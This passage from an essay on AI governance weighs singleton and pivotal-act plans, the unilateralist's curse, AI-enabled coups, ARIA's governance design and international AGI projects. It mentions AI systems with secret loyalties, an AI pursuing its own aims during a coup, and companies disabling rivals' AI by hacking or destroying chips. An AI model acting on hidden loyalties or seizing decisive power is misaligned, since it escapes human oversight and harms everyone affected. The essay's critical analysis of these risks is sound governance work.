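The dialogue with China could still affect the choice. In the model, mutual safety is an equilibrium only if both sides think mainstream AI is dangerous enough. Each side now judges that danger largely from its own tests and accidents, and a channel for reporting serious incidents would let it learn from the other's as well. Honest, alarming reports might convince both sides that the danger is high enough to justify holding back. The reports would make an agreement less likely if they were reassuring, or if either side suspected the other of exaggerating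 to slow it down.

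## Who is entitled to decide for everyone else?

A team that launched a singleton would bind everyone on Earth, including people who had never heard of the project, whereas a treaty binds the governments that sign it. The team might be mistaken about its system, or might use it for its own benefit. Even if the team were right and benevolent, nobody would have given it the authority to decide. These objections need separate answers, because a better proof reduces the chance of a mistake but doesn't make the builders less greedy or give them that authority.

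### When one mistaken team is enough

Suppose five teams can each launch a superintelligence without anyone's permission. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its system safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that none makes this mistake is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 41 per cent. With twenty teams, it would be about 88 per cent.

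Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all act for the common good and none is biased towards acting, as in the paper's model, the most optimistic person decides. The average of many estimates of the step's value tends to be close to the truth, but the highest tends to be too high, and more so as the number of people grows. For example, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

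Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone do so less often, by just enough to cancel the effect. They can pool their evidence and try to agree. If they can't communicate, each can ask what would have to be true for their own decision to matter.

Suppose five teams examine the same design, which has an even chance of being safe. Each team's verdict is right 90 per cent of the time, and any team that finds the design safe will launch it. Taken alone, one team's finding that the design is safe makes it 90 per cent likely to be safe. But that team's decision changes the outcome only if the other four have all found the design unsafe. In that case the odds that it is safe are 1 to 729 (0.9 × 0.1⁴ to 0.1 × 0.9⁴), so the team should not launch it.

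*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group, because people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That is correct, but a team would need to know roughly how many others could launch and how reliable they are. It would also need to doubt its own judgment, which it may not do enough if it believes it has proved its system safe.

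Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. In one of their cases, the physicist Joseph Rotblat decided on his own in 1939 to tell colleagues that a uranium bomb might be possible, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. A general rule against acting alone would also have stopped many inventors and whistleblowers. This objection is much weaker for a singleton, because people survived past unilateral mistakes and could often repair them, which may not be possible with a singleton.

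### What a convincing proof would change

If proofs cut each team's chance of error from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five teams would wrongly launch would fall from 41 to about 5 per cent. The other teams could also check a proof. If each team agreed to launch only after the other four had accepted its proof, the most optimistic team could no longer decide alone.

But the teams could accept the same proof and still disagree about launching, because no theorem shows that the goal is good. They could also share a false premise. If all five made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful launch would be 10 per cent instead of 41 per cent, but their unanimous approval would be no better evidence than one team's approval. An agreement to demand proofs also wouldn't bind a sixth team that never joined it.

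Letting rivals check a safety proof may also be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing information is sometimes the disputed action. To share its proof, a team might have to reveal how to build a superintelligence, and a rival could then build one with its own goal instead.

### Abuse, before and after the launch

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. He had in mind a company that plans to use its AI to shut down every other project by force, for example by hacking rivals, destroying their chips or threatening them. Such a company has to hire people who will accept its hostility towards the rest of the world. Other organisations then stop trusting it, and as it grows, its own staff stop trusting one another. Once it has a powerful system, it is under pressure to act before anyone can stop it. Employees who leave take knowledge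 of the plan with them, so rivals learn that they may be attacked, race harder and take more risks.

ARIA's game-theory model supports the last point. In that model, developers have a reason to honor an agreement only if the loser of the race expects to keep at least about half of the value. A company that intends to shut everyone else down would not leave the loser that share.

Critch accepted that humanity may need a way to disable runaway AI in an emergency, perhaps by destroying the hardware it runs on, but he objected to AI companies preparing it. A company close to building general AI could already show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help regulate the field. In the sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions. He conceded that this takes more coordination, but thought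 it might be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

Defenders of pivotal acts reply that the world will not become safe unless somebody takes a drastic step, and that unsafe AI may follow the first safe system within months. They also fear that a taboo on discussing such plans would only lead people to hide what they think. Secrecy is a real danger, but it also counts against the plan, since a company can hardly announce that it intends to disable its competitors. The argument about time is harder to answer, because demonstrations help only if governments respond quickly, and the alarming incidents of 2026 have so far led mostly to voluntary measures in the United States.

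The danger after a launch is that the builders keep the power for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) studied this possibility in *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They think leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. As the paper's summary points out, even dictators today depend on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants. Those people can refuse orders, but a ruler would no longer need their consent if AI could do their work.

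Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three risk factors. An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

The build-first plan creates the last of these conditions by design, because its team needs a decisive lead. Two of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues recommend would defeat the plan. One is for AI projects to share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders, and the other is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

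Proof could help prevent secret loyalties. If outsiders could read an AI's goal and confirm that the running system was the one the proof covered, the builders would find it much harder to hide a clause in their own favour. Without that scrutiny, a proof that an AI will obey its specification makes the AI a more dependable weapon for whoever wrote the specification.

The team that builds the first AI has to choose between a system nobody can correct and one that its operators can abuse. Yudkowsky's original design offered some protection against abuse, because the team would give up control at launch and a Friendly AI would refuse its makers as firmly as anyone else. MIRI's later target is a limited AI that does one decisive job under its operators' direction. This lets people correct mistakes, but it also gives the operators the means to stop everyone else.

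Abuse can also lead to error. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* observed that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other people to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would be its best opportunity to pursue them.

### Authority without anyone's consent

Even if the proof is correct, the goal is good and the team wants nothing for itself, the team would still have settled the future of about eight billion people without asking them. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will does wrong even if the operation succeeds, because the decision was hers. People under a kind ruler may live well, but only while the ruler remains kind. A proof that the singleton would never change could remove that uncertainty, but it would also mean that people could never choose a different arrangement unless the singleton's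 goal allowed it.

Yudkowsky argued for acting locally on the grounds that a plan that needs only a few capable people is more likely to work than one that needs a majority or everyone. That is a reason why a few people might have to build the AI, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to decide for everyone else, because it concerns only whose help the plan needs, not who has to live with the result.

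**Extrapolated volition as a fair procedure.** Yudkowsky's better answer was to have the AI follow humanity's extrapolated volition instead of the team's own values, so the programmers would count only as a handful of people among billions. His reasons in 2004 included not hijacking humanity's destiny and not giving people a motive to fight over the first version of the code. If every team would write the same impartial goal, it matters less which team wins. This is an advantage over a goal that names a nation, a religion or the programmers' favourite principles.

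Under this procedure, the programmers still have to decide whose minds to include, how to idealise them and how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. If 70 per cent of extrapolated humanity favoured some irreversible change, the AI would make it under a 60 per cent threshold but not under an 80 per cent one. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolated humanity would correct a poor starting procedure, but that procedure determines what the AI takes extrapolated humanity to want.

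Extrapolated volition also lacks real consent, because a person who would agree after years of reflection has not agreed yet and may never do so. National constitutions begin with a few drafters too, but living people can usually ratify, amend or overthrow them. Under extrapolated volition, the AI might overrule people's present objections on the grounds that wiser versions of themselves would not object.

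One argument against waiting for consent is that people would die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, and a Friendly superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. It might also arrive just in time to stop an unsafe superintelligence. On this view, waiting is a choice, and a team that waited for the world to vote would be responsible for the people who died during the delay.

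The argument is serious, but it supports haste only under particular assumptions. The sixty million people who die each year are about 0.7 per cent of those now alive. Suppose the AI would end all death at once if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. Waiting a year to do more checking would then save more of the people now alive than it lost if the checking lowered the risk of failure by more than about 0.7 percentage points. But if waiting raised the risk from somebody else's AI by more than the checking lowered the risk from the team's own, the team should go ahead. The team itself would have to estimate both figures, and it would have a strong incentive to believe that its own system was ready and that its rivals were dangerous.

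Most people accept that a stranger may break down a door to rescue someone from a fire. The stranger may do so because there is no time to ask, the damage is small compared with the danger, and the owner gets the house back afterwards. A brief, limited act to stop an unsafe AI could meet similar conditions, but a permanent singleton could not, because people would never get back the control they lost. Its builders would also struggle to claim there was no time to ask, since Yudkowsky first published the idea in 2001.

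### Who would decide under the staged plan?

The staged plan spreads decisions over many organisations, which makes each one less powerful but does not remove the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty countries can each license a DNA screener, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a flawed one. If their errors are independent, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one country approves it. A pathogen made there could then spread to the countries that refused. The problem is smaller for electricity, because a bad controller mostly harms the grid it runs.

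ARIA's 2024 design concentrated the most power in the single organisation that would do the machine learning. Dalrymple wanted it to have strict non-disclosure agreements and rules on staff devices, and to keep most inventions as trade secrets. A "diverse board" would weigh the benefits and risks to humanity before it published or sold anything.

ARIA did not specify who would choose that board. When Dalrymple invited the first proposals in April 2025, ARIA acknowledged in the notice that it did not have the answers on the best governance structure and asked applicants to supply them. In the second round, which Dalrymple opened that June, applicants had up to 40 pages to describe the organisation and only 10 for the technology. They had to explain how they would appoint and replace board members, and how they would stop anyone from later changing the organisation's non-profit status. For-profit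 companies and universities could not run the work directly, but an AI company could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board.

These were sensible questions, and the build-first plan never had an equivalent process for answering them. But the board would have had divided duties, because it was to serve humanity at large while applicants also had to show that the organisation would remain "an asset to the UK" and do most of its research there. ARIA exists under an Act of Parliament, so it can claim an indirect mandate from British voters, but not from people elsewhere, who would also have been affected by the results.

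Outsiders' intended role in release decisions also shrank. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted social scientists to develop processes through which diverse groups would make "go/no-go decisions" about each new deployment, release or publication. By April 2025, the researchers were still expected to develop ways for such groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, but the organisation would have its own process for go/no-go decisions, which the researchers would check for weaknesses. ARIA then cancelled the competition before selecting anyone, so the board never faced a real decision. Because ARIA now expects general models to supply most of the missing skills, control over those skills falls to the companies that make the models.

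### What can public deliberation offer?

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A limit of one in a million may seem reasonable to a company that earns the profits but not to the people who live next to its equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society's criteria for risk should "ideally" come from collective deliberation. Under that wording, a regulator, or even a developer, could set the limit alone and still call the system guaranteed safe.

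ARIA's six teams are meant to make deliberation more practical. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann asks how people with different interests can settle on a specification when nobody fully knows their preferences. One approach that interests her is the bargaining solution, a mathematical rule for choosing a compromise. The best known, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the option that maximizes the product of all sides' gains over having no deal.

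Suppose electricity customers and the neighbours of a large battery site have to agree on a safety limit. If they can't, nobody builds the site. The gains below are illustrative.

| Safety limit | Customers' gain | Neighbours' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Nash's rule selects the medium limit. Adding the gains would give the medium and loose limits the same score, although the loose one leaves the neighbours with almost nothing. Nash's rule protects the weaker side to some extent because it multiplies the gains, so the score falls to zero if either side gains nothing. But the result depends on what happens without a deal. If the company could build the site anyway, the neighbours would have much less to bargain with. The rule also doesn't determine who should take part, and people left out of the negotiation, including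 future generations, may bear some of the risk.

A specification that people can read still helps considerably. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI makes democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can examine and discuss a concrete specification and the assumptions behind it. Outsiders can do little of this if a company trains and tests its AI using secret methods.

The advantage is greatest for rules that ordinary people can understand. Voters can debate whether a controller may disconnect a hospital before a factory, but most would depend on experts to tell them whether ten pages of formulas express the rule they agreed on. Publishing the rules also doesn't oblige anyone to listen to objections. Ammann therefore asks which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge once people are using it. Certificates that expire give the public regular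 chances to object, but objections matter only if someone has the power to refuse renewal.

The 2024 plan would also have made one decision for the whole world. Dalrymple wanted the main developers to use their most powerful AI only inside safeguards until the acute risk period ended. People who might have benefited from faster progress would have had to wait, perhaps for ten years or more, whether or not they had agreed. But they could have changed the policy later, which gives it a better claim to authority than a launch that can't be undone.

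### One project under international control

Some people have proposed a middle way in which governments build the decisive AI together. The phrase "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, covers proposals that range from a shared research centre to a single site for all the most dangerous work. The strictest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023. Its member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and ban anyone else in the world from developing advanced AI.

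A joint project could lift the unilateralist's curse by replacing several separate launch decisions with one vote. Return to the five parties that each misjudge a system 10 per cent of the time, and let them vote on a single design:

| Votes needed to launch | Chance of launching an unsafe system | Chance of rejecting a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| Three of five | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
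| Four of five | 0.05 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Five of five | 0.001 per cent | 41 per cent |

The bottom row shows the curse in reverse, which Bostrom and colleagues say arises when any one party can spoil a plan. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. For an irreversible launch, requiring four votes out of five looks like a reasonable compromise. But the figures depend on independent judgements, and governments that relied on the same scientists and the same proof would often be wrong together.

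Governments would vote on their interests as well as the evidence, and a state might not accept being outvoted on a question of its own survival. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected these terms and built its own bomb.

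CERN avoided such conflicts partly because its work threatened nobody. Its founding convention rules out military research and requires it to publish its results. A superintelligence project would have to keep its most important results secret, since a single leak could end its monopoly. That secrecy would make it harder for members to tell whether somebody was cheating. Proof certificates could help. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them to the inspections that made several nuclear treaties possible, because parties that do not trust each other can check the same evidence.

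International control would not fully prevent abuse, either. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials among the likely leaders of a coup, and the country hosting the project could send in soldiers. The members could reduce this danger by dividing the access keys so that no state could run the system alone, or by placing essential hardware in different countries. Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits for secret loyalties, but the members would have to audit a system more capable than their auditors.

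The project would have a much stronger claim to authority than a private team because many governments would have approved it, and some of them would answer to voters. It would still decide for countries that had not joined and for people whose governments never consult them. Giving each member state one vote, as CERN does, can also represent people very unequally, because a country of one million people counts as much as one of a billion.

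The joint project's greatest difficulty is banning everyone else from building a superintelligence. Governments able to enforce that ban would already have stopped the race, so they would not need to launch one quickly. They could keep the ban in force while they consulted their citizens, tested limited systems and decided whether to build a superintelligence at all. Without the ban, the project would be another competitor in the race, and it would have more partners to consult than any of its rivals.
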